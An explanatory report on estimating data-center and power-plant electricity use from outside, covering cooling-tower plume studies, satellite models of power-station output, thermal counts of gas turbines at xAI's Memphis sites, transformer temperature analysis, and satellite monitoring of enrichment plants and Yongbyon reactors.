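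In the H-Area readings, the tower's exhaust was warmer when the tower was removing less heat, so an analyst who assumed that a warmer tower was removing more heat would have been wrong. With the fan on, the exhaust averaged 1.2 °C cooler than the outside air, even though the tower was shedding heat. Evaporation drew heat from the air as well as from the water, so the air left cooler but more humid. With the fan off, the exhaust averaged 7.3 °C warmer than the outside air, although the water cooled by little more than a third as much. The two sets of readings cover different months, so the weather explains part of the difference.

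These tests were easier than the real task because Aleman and Garrett gave the inner model the measured temperature of the incoming water, which an analyst with only an image has to infer. The table therefore shows only the tower model's error. Any error in the throat or deck temperature, or in the assumed flows of air and water, adds to this.

Missing data can be a problem even with access to the site. *Calculation of Nuclear Reactor Cooling Tower Performance With Limited Data Streams* describes work by three US national laboratories on a reactor's cooling tower. The standard calculation needs five quantities, and two of them, the airflow and the temperature of the water leaving each cell, were unavailable. The researchers calculated the airflow at rated conditions to within 3.9% of the manufacturer's figure. Their average errors in the temperature of the water leaving the four cells ranged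 from 0.3 to 1.6 °C. An error of 1.6 °C would have been half of the average cooling at F-Area with the fan on.

### Estimating heat from the size of a plume

The size of a visible plume could also help indicate heat load, since more heat produces a larger plume in the same weather. The Vogtle team calculated plume volumes from camcorder footage taken from three angles. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* reports that these volumes were typically 20–30% larger than those in the team's simulations, and one was twice as large. The team had expected to overestimate, because a shape reconstructed from outlines includes every hollow that doesn't show in any of them, and three angles leave many hollows hidden.

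Infrared images at Vogtle showed the plume's maximum temperature changing as one reactor's power fell during a shutdown, in agreement with the tower's calculated energy balance. The calculation worked for large plumes, but gave temperatures several degrees too low for small ones. The team thought MTI would need a large, stable plume, two views of it and its shadow in sunlight to estimate the plume's volume from orbit.

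*Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images* (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger test at a gas-fired power station in the southeastern United States. The station's 12-cell tower discharges 400–700 MW of heat, comparable to a very large data center, although the average across the measurements was slightly below this range, at 378 MW. Eight ground cameras around the tower photographed the plume simultaneously. Thousands of photographs yielded 289 plume volumes, ranging from about a thousand to more than two million cubic meters.

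A neural network first outlined the plume in each photograph. The software then divided the air above the tower into small cubes and deleted every cube that looked clear from any of the eight cameras. The remaining cubes gave the plume's volume.

To estimate heat from the plume's volume, the researchers simulated how a plume rises, mixes with drier air, condenses and evaporates. They started with a low exhaust temperature, raised it until the simulated plume was as large as the real one, and used the heat leaving the tower in that simulation as their estimate. The method is similar to CTTool's, except that it matches a volume instead of a temperature.

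With weather data averaged from 11 regional airports, the estimates averaged 343 MW, 9% less than the measured 378 MW. Individual estimates were off by an average of 103 MW. In a later analysis of the same 289 cases, *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024) found that individual errors ranged from almost nothing to 118% and averaged 28%. The R-squared was 0.36, so the estimates accounted for only about a third of the variation in the tower's actual heat output.

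The published figures imply that guessing the average output of 378 MW every time would have been more accurate than estimating output from single images. The estimates had a root-mean-square error of 138 MW, while measured output varied around its average with a standard deviation of roughly 85 MW. An outsider wouldn't know the average beforehand, and the plumes are useful for finding it. They are much less useful for detecting a one-fifth increase in a familiar plant's output.

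Humidity caused much of the error. A plume lasts longer in damp air, so its size depends heavily on the gap between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which water starts to condense. Sobecki and colleagues found that an error of 1 °C in this gap changes the average estimate by 17%. Their average estimate was within 2% of the measured value when they used weather data from only the six urban or military airports, but 21% too low when they used the five rural ones. They suggested possible reasons for the difference, such as warmer air in cities and damper air near forests, but didn't know which was right. The 2% figure therefore partly reflects a lucky choice of stations, and an analyst who didn't know the true value would have no obvious reason to prefer the urban ones.

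Other weaknesses mattered less. The neural network drew its outlines about 11 pixels too far inside the plume, and correcting this raised the average estimate from 94% to 98% of the measured value. The 2024 study also adjusted the two coefficients that set how quickly the plume draws in outside air, but after 867,000 simulations the average error had fallen only from 28.3% to 28.0%. This suggests that the error came from the weather data and the simplicity of the plume model.

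Averaging many images helped far more. Sobecki and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of cases and averaged the errors within each group. The error was 4.5% for groups of 50 and 2.4% for all 289 cases. Gusts and ragged plume edges push some estimates up and others down, so these errors largely cancel. Averaging doesn't remove errors that push every estimate in the same direction, so the estimates based on rural airports would have stayed about 21% low however many plumes the researchers had added.

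Collecting 50 images would also take three to ten years at the rate MTI imaged the nuclear stations. A satellite that takes images on order could be much faster, but the average would still describe the whole collection period. If a data center ran at full load for one week and half load for the next, the average of images from both weeks could be accurate without revealing the change.

### A neural network with help from the plant

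In the last part of the 2024 study, the researchers trained small neural networks on two-thirds of the 289 cases and tested them on the rest. A network with ten internal units reached an R-squared of 0.986 in this test. It reached 0.969 in a second test, which divided the data into five parts and held out each in turn. Taken at face value, these results would solve the problem of estimating heat load from a single image.

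But the network also used plant data that an outsider wouldn't have. Besides the plume's volume, the weather and the earlier model's estimate, its inputs included the exhaust air temperature and whether each of the 12 fans was on, both supplied by the plant, and an exhaust speed calculated from plant data. The fans and exhaust speed give the airflow. Because the exhaust is saturated with vapor, its temperature also gives its humidity, and the weather data describe the incoming air. An engineer could use these numbers in a heat balance to estimate the heat output without looking at the plume. The high R-squared is therefore weak evidence that heat output can be estimated from photographs. Sobecki and colleagues report no test with the plant's inputs removed.

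To replace those inputs with satellite data, an analyst would have to take the exhaust temperature from a thermal image of the throat. With all 12 fans running and the exhaust at about 35 °C, an error of 1 K would change the heat estimate by roughly 40 MW, or about a tenth of the tower's average output. The Rochester corrections alone range from 1 to 9 K. The fans are more promising, since a sharp enough image may show which ones are turning. Between 4 and 12 were on at any time in this study, so a wrong count would cause a large error in the heat estimate.

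Training is another obstacle, because the network learned from the measured heat output of the same tower it was later tested on. For a site that supplies no data, an analyst would have to train on other towers and hope that the relationship held for one with different fans, spacing and climate. The Savannah River researchers' tower stands in a humid region where the wind averages about 1 m/s, and their plume model doesn't account for freezing weather. Testing on a held-out third of the cases gives little evidence of whether the network would work on other towers, because those cases come from the same tower and possibly from the same days as the training cases.

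A fair test would train a network on several towers without any operator data, then apply it to a tower outside the training set. Sobecki and colleagues say that the method needs testing at other sites. I would expect accuracy to fall much of the way to the physical model's, but perhaps not all the way, since a network might learn to correct some of that model's systematic errors.

Even a network that passed would work only at sites with cooling towers. Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers produce no visible plume, and these experiments didn't include them.

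## Estimating power from the supply side: power stations, turbines and substations

Outsiders can also estimate a data center's power use from the equipment that generates and delivers its electricity. The best evidence on this approach comes from power stations, because some countries publish each station's hourly output. Researchers can train models on many stations and test them on others, which was not possible in the ground-camera experiments because they covered a single cooling tower.

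### Learning from metered power stations

Most countries don't report how much electricity each power station generates, according to the World Resources Institute's *Estimating Power Plant Generation in the Global Power Plant Database*. Climate TRACE, a coalition that tracks greenhouse gas emissions, uses satellite images to fill part of this gap. WattTime's *Climate TRACE* dates the work to 2019, when two of the coalition's founding members won a Google.org grant to monitor power stations from space.

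Researchers pair each satellite image of a power station with the output the station reported at that moment, expressed as a capacity factor (the share of its maximum output it was generating). They use these pairs to train a model to predict the capacity factor from an image. Training requires the metered output records, which Climate TRACE calls "ground truth". Researchers then apply the model to stations without public meters, average its predictions over weeks or months, and multiply by each station's known capacity to estimate its average output in megawatts.

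The fullest published account is *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (Couture and colleagues, 2024). It uses the white plumes that rise from large natural draft cooling towers, like those at Vogtle, and from the chimneys of coal plants with wet scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust and saturate it with water. Smoke is a poor indicator because efficient plants with good pollution controls produce little smoke that a satellite can see.

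The images came from Sentinel-2, Landsat 8 and PlanetScope, a fleet of about 130 small satellites that photograph the land daily with 3 m pixels. The training stations were in the United States, Europe and Australia, had a capacity of at least 500 MW and burned mostly coal. Of these, 74 had cooling towers and 99 had scrubbers. After discarding cloudy and faulty images, the team had about 76,000 for the towers and 96,000 for the scrubbers. They counted a station as "on" if it was generating more than 5% of its capacity.

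Couture and colleagues applied two types of model to small patches of the image around each tower or chimney. One type, a set of decision trees, used simple statistics such as a patch's average brightness. To distinguish vapor from white buildings, it also used a version of each image from which the team had subtracted the station's usual appearance. The other type was a neural network already trained to recognize features in aerial photographs, including clouds. A final model combined the predictions from all the satellites into an average capacity factor for the previous 30 days.

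The team divided the map into a grid, sorted the cells into four groups, and tested each model on a group it hadn't been trained on. This kept neighboring stations in the same group, so a model couldn't do well just by recognizing a station or its surroundings. The team also collected data from more stations outside the training set, including some in India and Türkiye.

### How accurate the estimates were

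The table gives typical errors (root-mean-square) as a percentage of a station's capacity. The single-image figures are for Sentinel-2 and PlanetScope.

| Estimate | Held-out training stations | Additional stations | Always guessing the training average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, cooling towers | 20–22% | 22–24% | 34% |
| One image, scrubbers | 26–30% | 39–49% (3 stations) | 34% |
| 30-day average, cooling towers | 15% | 20% | 27% |
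| 30-day average, scrubbers | 20% | 32% (4 stations) | 27% (36% for the 4 stations) |

The guesses in the last column are for held-out stations unless marked otherwise. The tower models clearly help estimate output, but estimates from a single image have a large error. A 1,000 MW station generating 500 MW could easily be estimated at 300 or 700 MW.

The models were better at telling whether a station was running. The tower models for Sentinel-2 and PlanetScope scored 0.93–0.96 on held-out training stations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering "on" scores 0.5. Their scores fell to 0.74–0.78 on the additional stations, so even on-or-off judgments can be much less reliable at unfamiliar sites. Their estimates of output became only slightly worse on those stations.

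Sentinel-2, with 10 m pixels, did about as well as PlanetScope, with 3 m pixels, but Landsat's 30 m optical pixels gave worse results. PlanetScope's main advantage was its daily coverage. Sharper images would probably matter more for data centers, because their cooling towers are smaller than those at power stations.

Over a full year, the typical error was 12% of capacity for the European training stations and 17% for the American ones. The 50 stations in India are a better test, because the models had no training data from that country. The error there was 14%, compared with 20% for the simple method of giving every station the national average for its fuel. For eight stations in Türkiye, the error was 24%, compared with 32% for national averages. The models did worse than the simple method for the seven Australian training stations, with an error of 20% against 18%.

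The overall error in energy was 1.75 terawatt-hours a year per station, equal to 200 MW of continuous power, or as much as a large data center uses. That is small compared with the output of the world's largest power stations, and Couture and colleagues reasonably argue that the method can separate heavily used stations from lightly used ones. But it couldn't show whether a station had begun to supply an extra 100 MW to a new data center nearby.

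More images would not solve this. One group of 78 stations had an average of 836 observations each over four years, or about 200 a year. If the errors were independent, averaging 200 observations would reduce a single-image error of 20% to less than 2%. The annual errors were several times larger than that, so much of the error must repeat from image to image at the same station.

Couture and colleagues identify several likely causes. The models' predictions tend toward the middle of the range, so they are too low for stations running at high output. This may explain the Australian results, where estimates for the training stations were too low by an average of 12% of capacity. All three satellites pass over in mid-morning, and 93% of the training stations are in the United States and Europe. The models may therefore have learned how a morning image relates to monthly output in those regions,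 and their estimates could be wrong where stations follow a different daily schedule. Hot, dry weather also makes plumes faint or invisible.

The bias toward average values would be a particular problem for checking a limit on power. A data center training a large AI model may run close to full load for weeks, and an estimation model trained mostly on half-used sites would tend to underestimate its power use. Training the estimation model would also be difficult, because researchers would need hourly electricity records from many data centers, matched to images, and operators rarely publish these records.

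### Plants without a visible plume

Couture and colleagues applied their models to 1,042 stations in 41 countries, which make up 3% of the world's power stations but emit about 32% of the carbon dioxide from fuel-burning ones. Many of the rest have no suitable plume. Some use dry cooling, which is more common in arid places. Others release their heat into rivers or the sea, as the Pilgrim nuclear station did. Gas plants don't need sulfur scrubbers, and their exhaust is often invisible.

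For stations without a usable plume, Climate TRACE has used national averages. Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, compared both kinds of estimate with Vulcan, a database built from US emissions monitors and fuel records. These are the results for 2019:

| Climate TRACE method | US stations compared | Average difference from Vulcan | Standard deviation | Within 20% of Vulcan |
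|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumes and machine learning | 65 | −1.1% | 46.4% | 43% |
| National averages | 1,726 | −50.0% | 117.7% | 8.7% |

The plume estimates had almost no bias on average, but more than half of the estimates for individual stations were off by over 20%. Part of this spread comes from the conversion to emissions, since stations emit different amounts of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Vulcan's estimates are also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.5% below to 10.4% above. Gurney owns a stake in a company that distributes the Vulcan data, although the comparison uses mostly public records.

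The accuracy may be worse in countries without meters, because most of the American stations in Gurney's comparison were probably in the training data of at least one of the four versions of Climate TRACE's model. Climate TRACE's published estimates are averages of the predictions of all four versions.

National averages failed because few power stations run close to the average. Climate TRACE's figures implied that an American gas-fired station ran at a capacity factor of 0.33. Almost a third of the gas-fired stations in the comparison ran at about 0.02, mostly as reserves for times of high demand. Data centers could vary similarly. Two sites with the same cooling equipment might have very different loads if one is fully occupied and the other is still waiting for chips, so an industry average would be an unreliable estimate for either.

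Climate TRACE continues to revise its inventory. Version 5.5.0 came with a list of changes for each sector, so tests of older releases may not describe the latest estimates exactly. Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2026) updated the American comparison in *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant* and found that agreement had improved in some respects and worsened in others. They still advise caution in using the estimates below the national level.

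Satellites can also detect gases from burning fuel. *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data* (Deb and Das, 2025) combines carbon dioxide maps with measurements of nitrogen dioxide, which combustion also releases. This approach does not require a visible plume, but observations have been scarce. In the largest earlier study that Couture and colleagues cite, 78 power stations averaged 1.4 usable carbon dioxide observations each over four years.

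### Gas turbines at xAI's data centers

If a power station feeds the grid, even a perfect estimate of its output reveals little about any one customer's electricity use. Estimating from generator output works better for a data center with its own generators. The most closely watched example is the group of sites that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has built around Memphis, on the Tennessee-Mississippi border. The company brought in gas turbines to supplement the grid, and residents and campaigners wanted to know how many it was running.

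In April 2025, the number of turbines in operation was in dispute. WREG, a local television station, reported that Memphis's mayor, after speaking with the company, said the site had 35 turbines and was using only 15. The same month, the Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images that showed more than 30 turbines in operation, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. Both could be accurate if they describe different days, but the images show that 15 was not a safe upper limit.

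Thermal cameras suit this task because turbine exhaust is hot, typically around 500 °C. At that temperature, the inside of an exhaust stack radiates about 44 times as much as ground at 27 °C. In the mid-wave infrared, which HotSat-2 records, the ratio is roughly a thousand. A stack could therefore stand out clearly even if it fills only a small part of a 3.5 m pixel, whereas a row of coolers 10 K warmer than its surroundings might not.

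xAI had built a second data center, Colossus 2, and parked 27 more turbines on trailers at Southaven, just across the state line. Floodlight's follow-up thermal images, taken by drone in late January 2026, showed 15 of them running. Public records obtained by Floodlight showed that 18 had run at some point since November 2025. The NAACP (2026), a civil rights organization, says in its lawsuit that xAI installed and began operating all 27 between August and December 2025.

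The dispute in Mississippi was mainly about law. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had ruled on January 15 that such turbines needed permits, but the state regulator considered turbines on trailers exempt. In its reply to Floodlight, the regulator referred to "the turbines currently operating at the Southaven facility", so it didn't contest the evidence from the images that they were running.

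These counts give quite different power estimates. Suppose every turbine at Southaven could generate 15 MW. An analyst with an ordinary photograph would count 27 turbines and estimate a capacity of 405 MW. With the thermal images, the analyst would count only 15 running turbines, which could produce at most 225 MW at that moment. If those 15 were at 60% of full power, the actual output would be 135 MW. This last figure is hard to estimate from thermal images because a turbine's exhaust stays very hot over much of its operating range.

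An analyst would also have to know what the turbines were for. The county approved 15 permanent turbines for the first Memphis site, and the Greater Memphis Chamber described them as a secondary emergency backup. If so, they would add nothing to the site's normal draw. But Floodlight, using a drone, found some of them running in late January. They might have been covering a grid shortage, undergoing tests or supplying the site routinely, and an analyst couldn't tell which from one image.

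Turbine output is only part of a site's supply:

facility power = power from the grid + power from on-site generators + power from batteries

The battery term can be large, and it is negative while the batteries are charging. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) reports that Canary Media counted 720 Tesla battery containers at Colossus 2 in a satellite image from July 11. Neither Tesla nor the data center's operator has confirmed the number or published the containers' specifications. If each container holds 3.9 megawatt-hours, as recent models do, they could supply about 700 MW for four hours. During those hours, the grid connection might carry almost no power while the servers ran as usual.

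The number of turbines has also changed quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported in July that regulators' emails showed 59 unpermitted turbines for Colossus 2. Novaknown reports 69 temporary turbines operating at Southaven that month. The two sources may have counted different things. Either way, an image from January would have been badly out of date by summer, and at least in this case the regulators' emails were as useful as any picture.

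### Reading a substation

To estimate power drawn from the grid, analysts examine the substation. Its transformers are large steel tanks with banks of radiators on their sides, often separated by concrete walls in case of fire. Engineers rate them in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data center are close to megawatts. An analyst can estimate a transformer's rating from its size and the voltage of the incoming line, and by comparing it with known models. The estimate is approximate because extra fans or pumps can raise the rating without changing the tank's size much.

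The incoming power lines provide a check. The most that a three-phase line can carry is:

power = √3 × voltage × current

Taller towers and longer strings of insulators indicate a higher voltage. A 138-kilovolt line that can safely carry 1,000 amperes has a limit of about 239 MVA, while a 345-kilovolt line that can safely carry 2,000 amperes has a limit of about 1,195 MVA. The safe current depends on the thickness and number of wires and on the weather, since wind and cold air cool them. The wires get warmer as the current rises, but a wire 3 cm thick covers less than 1% of the width of a 3.5 m pixel.

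Substations usually have spare capacity, so adding up the transformers' ratings overestimates the site's power. Suppose a data center has four 100 MVA transformers and must keep running if one fails. Its dependable capacity is then 300 MVA. The operator may have designed the site for a peak of 240 MW and be drawing 180 MW today. An estimate of 400 MVA, based on the photograph alone, would be more than twice the actual draw. The gap is larger at a site under construction, where the substation may be ready long before the last servers arrive.

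Some substations also serve nearby homes or factories, and indoor ones hide their transformers. But when a substation serves only the data center, its transformers and lines set a useful upper limit on the power the data center can draw from the grid. An operator would find it hard to exceed that limit for long without adding equipment that a later image could show. The limit doesn't include power from on-site turbines.

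### Load from a transformer's temperature

A transformer turns a little of the power that passes through it into heat. Some of this loss comes from magnetizing the iron core and is roughly constant whenever the transformer is connected. The rest comes from current in the windings and grows with the square of the load. Oil carries the heat to the radiators and is hottest at the top of the tank.

The standard equation, which appears in the loading guide of the IEEE, an engineering association, gives the temperature of this top oil once it has settled:

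rise above air temperature = rated rise × [(K² × R + 1) / (R + 1)]ⁿ

K is the load divided by the rated load. R is the winding loss at rated load divided by the constant core loss. The exponent n depends on the cooling and is usually 0.8 without fans and 0.9 with them.

A 100 MVA transformer with its fans running might have a rated rise of 50 K, an R of 5 and an n of 0.9. At full load K is 1, the term in brackets is also 1, and the oil is 50 K above the air. At half load the term in brackets is (0.25 × 5 + 1) / 6, or 0.375. Raised to the power 0.9 this is 0.414, so the oil is about 21 K above the air. When the transformer is connected but carries no load, the oil is still 10 K above the air. If the air is at 20 °C, the oil is at 70 °C at full load, 41 °C at half load and 30 °C at no load.

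The temperature difference between half and full load is almost 30 K, larger than many of the signals from cooling equipment. However, because of the 10 K rise at no load, a warm switchyard, like the one analysts have noted at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site, shows that the equipment is connected, but the transformers may be delivering very little power.

Estimating the load means using the equation to work back from temperature, and small temperature errors then matter most when the load is light. An error of 5 K at full load would give an estimate between 93% and 106% of the rating, while the same error at half load would give one between 36% and 61%.

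Errors of this size are easy to make. A satellite measures the surface temperature of the lid and radiators, which are cooler than the oil, and their paint and shape affect the reading. In daytime images, sunshine also warms the top of the tank, though the oil beneath absorbs some of the heat. Pixel size is another limit. A transformer and its radiators might cover 60 square meters, or 0.6% of a Landsat thermal pixel, so an oil temperature 21 K above the air would warm the pixel by only about 0.1 K. In a HotSat-2 image, the same equipment would cover about five pixels, many of them partly filled with gravel.

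Fans can cause larger errors than the sun. Many transformers have a higher rating with their fans on. Suppose the 100 MVA transformer is rated at 60 MVA without fans, with the same permitted rise of 50 K. A load of 60 MVA would heat its oil by 50 K with the fans off but only about 25 K with them on. An analyst who measured a rise of 25 K couldn't tell whether the transformer was carrying 60 MVA with fans or 19 MVA without them. Fans usually start automatically at a set oil temperature. Knowing that setting would help, but outsiders rarely know it.

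The oil also responds slowly, often taking about three hours to complete 63% of a change in temperature. If the load fell from full to half, the oil in the example would still be 31 K above the air three hours later. An analyst who assumed its temperature had settled would estimate a load of 72%. This delay blurs short changes in load, but it also makes cheating harder, because an operator who wanted cool transformers during a midnight satellite pass would have to reduce the load well before midnight.

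Redundancy makes estimation harder because it keeps transformers away from full load, where their temperature is most informative. In the earlier example, four 100 MVA transformers share a draw of 180 MW, so each runs at 45% of its rating. If they have the same specifications as the transformer in the worked example and an analyst misjudges every temperature by 5 K in the same direction, the estimate for the site could be as low as about 115 MW or as high as about 230 MW. Even the high figure is well below the 400 MVA suggested by a simple count, but the range is too wide to distinguish a draw of 150 MW from one of 200 MW.

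## What satellites revealed about reactors and enrichment plants

Long before AI data centers existed, arms-control researchers tried to monitor a similar kind of building, the gaseous diffusion plant. These plants enrich uranium, raising its share of the isotope uranium-235 until it can fuel a reactor or, at much higher levels, a bomb. Compressors push uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers in series, each enriching it very slightly. This electrical machinery fills a huge roofed hall and runs day and night. More than 90% of the electricity becomes heat, which leaves mostly through cooling towers or in discharged water.

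The Portsmouth plant in Ohio was one of the largest enrichment plants. *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000) gives its power draw at full output as about 2,260 MW, more than twice that of the gigawatt AI sites now appearing. Its three main buildings covered about 38 hectares, so they used about 6 kW per square meter of building. Khazna's planned site in Ajman would have about 1 kW of computing capacity per square meter.

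An accurate measurement of a diffusion plant's power would also have revealed its output, because each unit of enrichment work took about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity. This made Portsmouth a valuable target for a thermal satellite as well as an easy one.

### Two images of Portsmouth

The fullest published attempt is Bernstein (2001), *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*. Bernstein worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and wanted to know whether satellites could help verify a proposed treaty against producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Landsat 5 had taken about 200 archived images of the Portsmouth enrichment plant between 1988 and 1998, with thermal pixels 120 m wide. After Bernstein discarded the cloudy, corrupted and unviewable images, 50 remained, or about five a year.

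Bernstein analyzed two of the images. In February 1991 all three buildings were running. By March 1994 the operators had shut down 85–90% of the equipment in one of them, Building 326. The plant's records confirmed this, so comparing the two images could test whether a satellite could detect a large fall in activity inside one building.

Bernstein also calculated how warm the roofs should be. In steady conditions without sunshine, the heat that passes up through a roof equals the heat the roof loses to its surroundings:

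k × (T_inside − T_roof) / d = h × (T_roof − T_air) + ε × σ × (T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

The left side is conduction through the roof, where k is the roof material's conductivity (0.5 watts per meter per kelvin) and d is its thickness (0.1 m). On the right, h is the rate at which still air removes heat (10 watts per square meter per kelvin), and the last term is radiation, with temperatures in kelvins. Bernstein assumed the air under the ceiling was 60 °C. With outside air at 4 °C, the roof settles at 18 °C, 14 °C warmer than the air. On a summer day at 35 °C, the roof is only 6 °C warmer than the air.

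This is indirect evidence of the plant's electricity use. By the same equation, a roof at 18 °C passes about 210 watts per square meter, or 3.5% of the 6,000 watts that the plant used for each square meter of building. The roof's temperature depends on the temperature of the air under the ceiling, but if that air cooled from 60 to 50 °C, the roof would cool by only about 2.5 °C. The plant had adjustable roof vents, and heaters to keep the gas in its pipes warm, so the air under the ceiling might not have cooled in step with a drop in load.

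These were the measured roof temperatures, relative to the average for the whole scene:

| Building | February 1991 | March 1994 | Status in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | +11.8 °C | +21.7 °C | Running |
| 330 | +11.6 °C | +19.7 °C | Running |
| 326 | +11.1 °C | +17.7 °C | Mostly shut down |

Every roof was 11–22 °C warmer than the scene average, well above the likely errors of a few degrees. Bernstein concluded that, in clear weather and for most of the year, thermal images could very likely show that a large diffusion plant was running. The conclusion is reasonable, but neither image shows the plant fully shut down, and Bernstein acknowledges that sunshine would keep even an idle roof much warmer than the surrounding ground.

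The images were a poor guide to how heavily the equipment was being used. Building 326 stood out more from its surroundings in 1994, with most of its equipment off, than in 1991, with the equipment on. Wind probably explains much of the difference, because a breeze was blowing in 1991 and the air was calm in 1994. Bernstein calculates that a steady wind of 6.7 meters per second could cool the roofs by about 15 °C. Sunshine could warm them by 10–15 °C.

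Comparing buildings within one image removes much of the weather's effect. Building 326 was 0.6 °C cooler than Building 333 in 1991 and 4.0 °C cooler in 1994, when Building 326 was nearly idle. An analyst would expect this change, but the supplier's image processing could account for about 2 °C of the difference, and a 5% change in one roof's emissivity could account for another 2–3 °C. Buildings 333 and 330 also differed by 2.0 °C in 1994, although both were running, and Building 330 differed from Building 326 by the same amount. Bernstein judged the test inconclusive.

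Bernstein thought a change of several degrees would probably be detectable with calm, clear nights, sharper images and occasional on-site checks of roof emissivity. Five good images a year might be enough for a diffusion plant, because restarting part of one takes months. But an operator could hide a change by adding unrelated heat sources, altering the insulation or the roof's surface, or moving heat to another part of the site. Bernstein concluded that thermal images could trigger an inspection, help inspectors prepare for a visit or make visits less frequent, but could not serve as a "robust stand-alone monitoring tool".

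Smaller sites were harder to detect. According to Zhang, the diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in China, could draw at most about 86 MW, comparable to many data centers. Its main building was about 600 m long but only 60 m wide, half the width of a Landsat 5 thermal pixel. Zhang found no clear sign of a heated roof in an image from February 1989. Either the plant was not operating or its heat was too faint to detect.

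Zhang also describes an experiment by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The reactor shed its heat through cooling towers. Using its operating history, the researchers compared a Landsat image from a day when it was running with one from a day when it was shut down. They found no convincing sign of heat in the image of the running reactor. Landsat's thermal pixels have shrunk only from 120 to 100 m since then, so the same experiment could well fail today.

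### Signs of operation at Yongbyon

Most recent work of this kind concerns Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, which has two reactors beside the Kuryong River. Analysts call the older one the 5 MWe reactor, after its electrical output. It produces about 25 MW of heat and makes plutonium for weapons. The newer Experimental Light Water Reactor is designed to produce 100 MW of heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, has no access to the country and monitors it remotely, as UN News (2025) reported.

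Cooling water is the most useful sign that a reactor is operating. The 5 MWe reactor's pumps draw water from the river, pass it through heat exchangers and return it warmer. Outsiders can look for foam or turbulence at the outlet, a warm streak in a thermal image and, in winter, a strip of open water in the ice. They also look for steam from the turbine hall and melted snow on roofs. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Zhang writes, Landsat's thermal images showed that warm water had stopped flowing into the cooling pond, which meant that all four reactors were shut down.

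It is much harder to tell how much heat the water carries. Liu and Bermudez, in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*, concluded from an ice-free plume that the 5 MWe reactor had very likely restarted. They added that its power level was "impossible to estimate" without measuring the water's flow or temperature rise.

Suppose the reactor produces 25 MW of heat, turns 5 MW into electricity, and releases the other 20 MW into the river. Warming the water by 10 °C would then take a flow of about 480 kg a second. With the same temperature rise but a flow of 240 kg a second, the reactor would be releasing only 10 MW. The length of the ice-free strip isn't enough to distinguish between these two cases, because it also depends on the air temperature and the river's speed.

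A plume can grow while plutonium production falls. Zhang cites two thermal images of the lake that cooled the reactors at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex. In August 1987 the plume was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. In May 1993 it was larger and up to 15 °C warmer, although the last of the site's military plutonium reactors had closed in 1990. The heat presumably came from other reactors there, and the lake may have been colder in May than in August.

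Sharper thermal images helped at Yongbyon, but they left the main question open. *North Korea’s Pursuit of an ELWR*, published by 38 North, a website that analyzes North Korea, uses images that SatVu's first satellite took between October and December 2023. The images showed a warm building, steam and a plume of warm water at the 5 MWe reactor, leaving little doubt that it was running.

The light-water reactor, designed for four times the output of the older reactor, was harder to interpret. Its discharge was warmer and more plentiful, but its dome and turbine hall looked much cooler than the older reactor's buildings. The only distinct warm spot appeared to be its electrical switchyard. A switchyard warms up when it carries current in either direction, so this one could have been exporting power from the reactor or importing it from the grid to run tests.

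38 North suggested that the operators might have been testing the cooling system with a temporary heater before starting the reactor, or might have started it at low power. The reactor's concrete and steel shell, about 0.9 m thick, would hide some heat, but the analysts doubted that it could hide most of the heat. Some of the heat in the discharge may also have come from the older reactor, whose warm water drifts down the bank to what may be the newer reactor's intake.

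Two more years of images did not resolve this. *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (38 North, 2025) reports that water flowed from the newer reactor in June and July 2025, stopped in September and October, and resumed by November 13. It interprets this as testing before the reactor received its first fuel. According to Financial News (2026), the head of the IAEA said in March 2026 that the reactor had suspended operations from August to November and appeared to have resumed since. The two accounts roughly agree on when the water flowed, but not on whether a working reactor was heating it.

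### Checking Landsat against known operating periods

Early Landsat studies of Yongbyon reached only tentative conclusions. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* compares ten Landsat 7 images from September 2016 to June 2017. For most of that period, the analysts could say only that the 5 MWe reactor was running intermittently at a low level or not at all. They warned that wind could carry heat to the light-water reactor 120–150 m away, and that they were "pushing Landsat data to its limits".

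Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* was a later, more systematic study. It used 29 images from Landsat 8 and 9, about one a month from January 2022 to March 2024. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, converted each image to surface temperatures, then rescaled the temperatures to make summer and winter comparable. They compared the heat over the reactors with what UN experts, other satellite analysts and people they interviewed had said about when the reactors were running.

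The discussion of the reactors names 19 months, which divide as follows:

| Reported status | Strong heat pattern | Weak or no pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 8 months | 8 months |
| Interrupted | 0 months | 3 months |

Beyond Parallel emphasizes that there were no false positives, which would be images showing strong heat while the reactors were reportedly off. It concludes that a strong heat pattern in a future image would be good evidence that they were running. The support for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because there were only three interruptions. A method that gave a false alarm half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of giving none in three tries.

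In half of the named months when at least one reactor was reportedly running, the heat pattern was weak or missing. On February 7, 2023, the analysts saw no distinct heat over the 5 MWe reactor, although an optical image from three days earlier showed water coming out of its discharge pipe. They think the most likely reason for such misses is that Landsat isn't sensitive enough. A reactor that has just started may also need hours or days to warm its surroundings.

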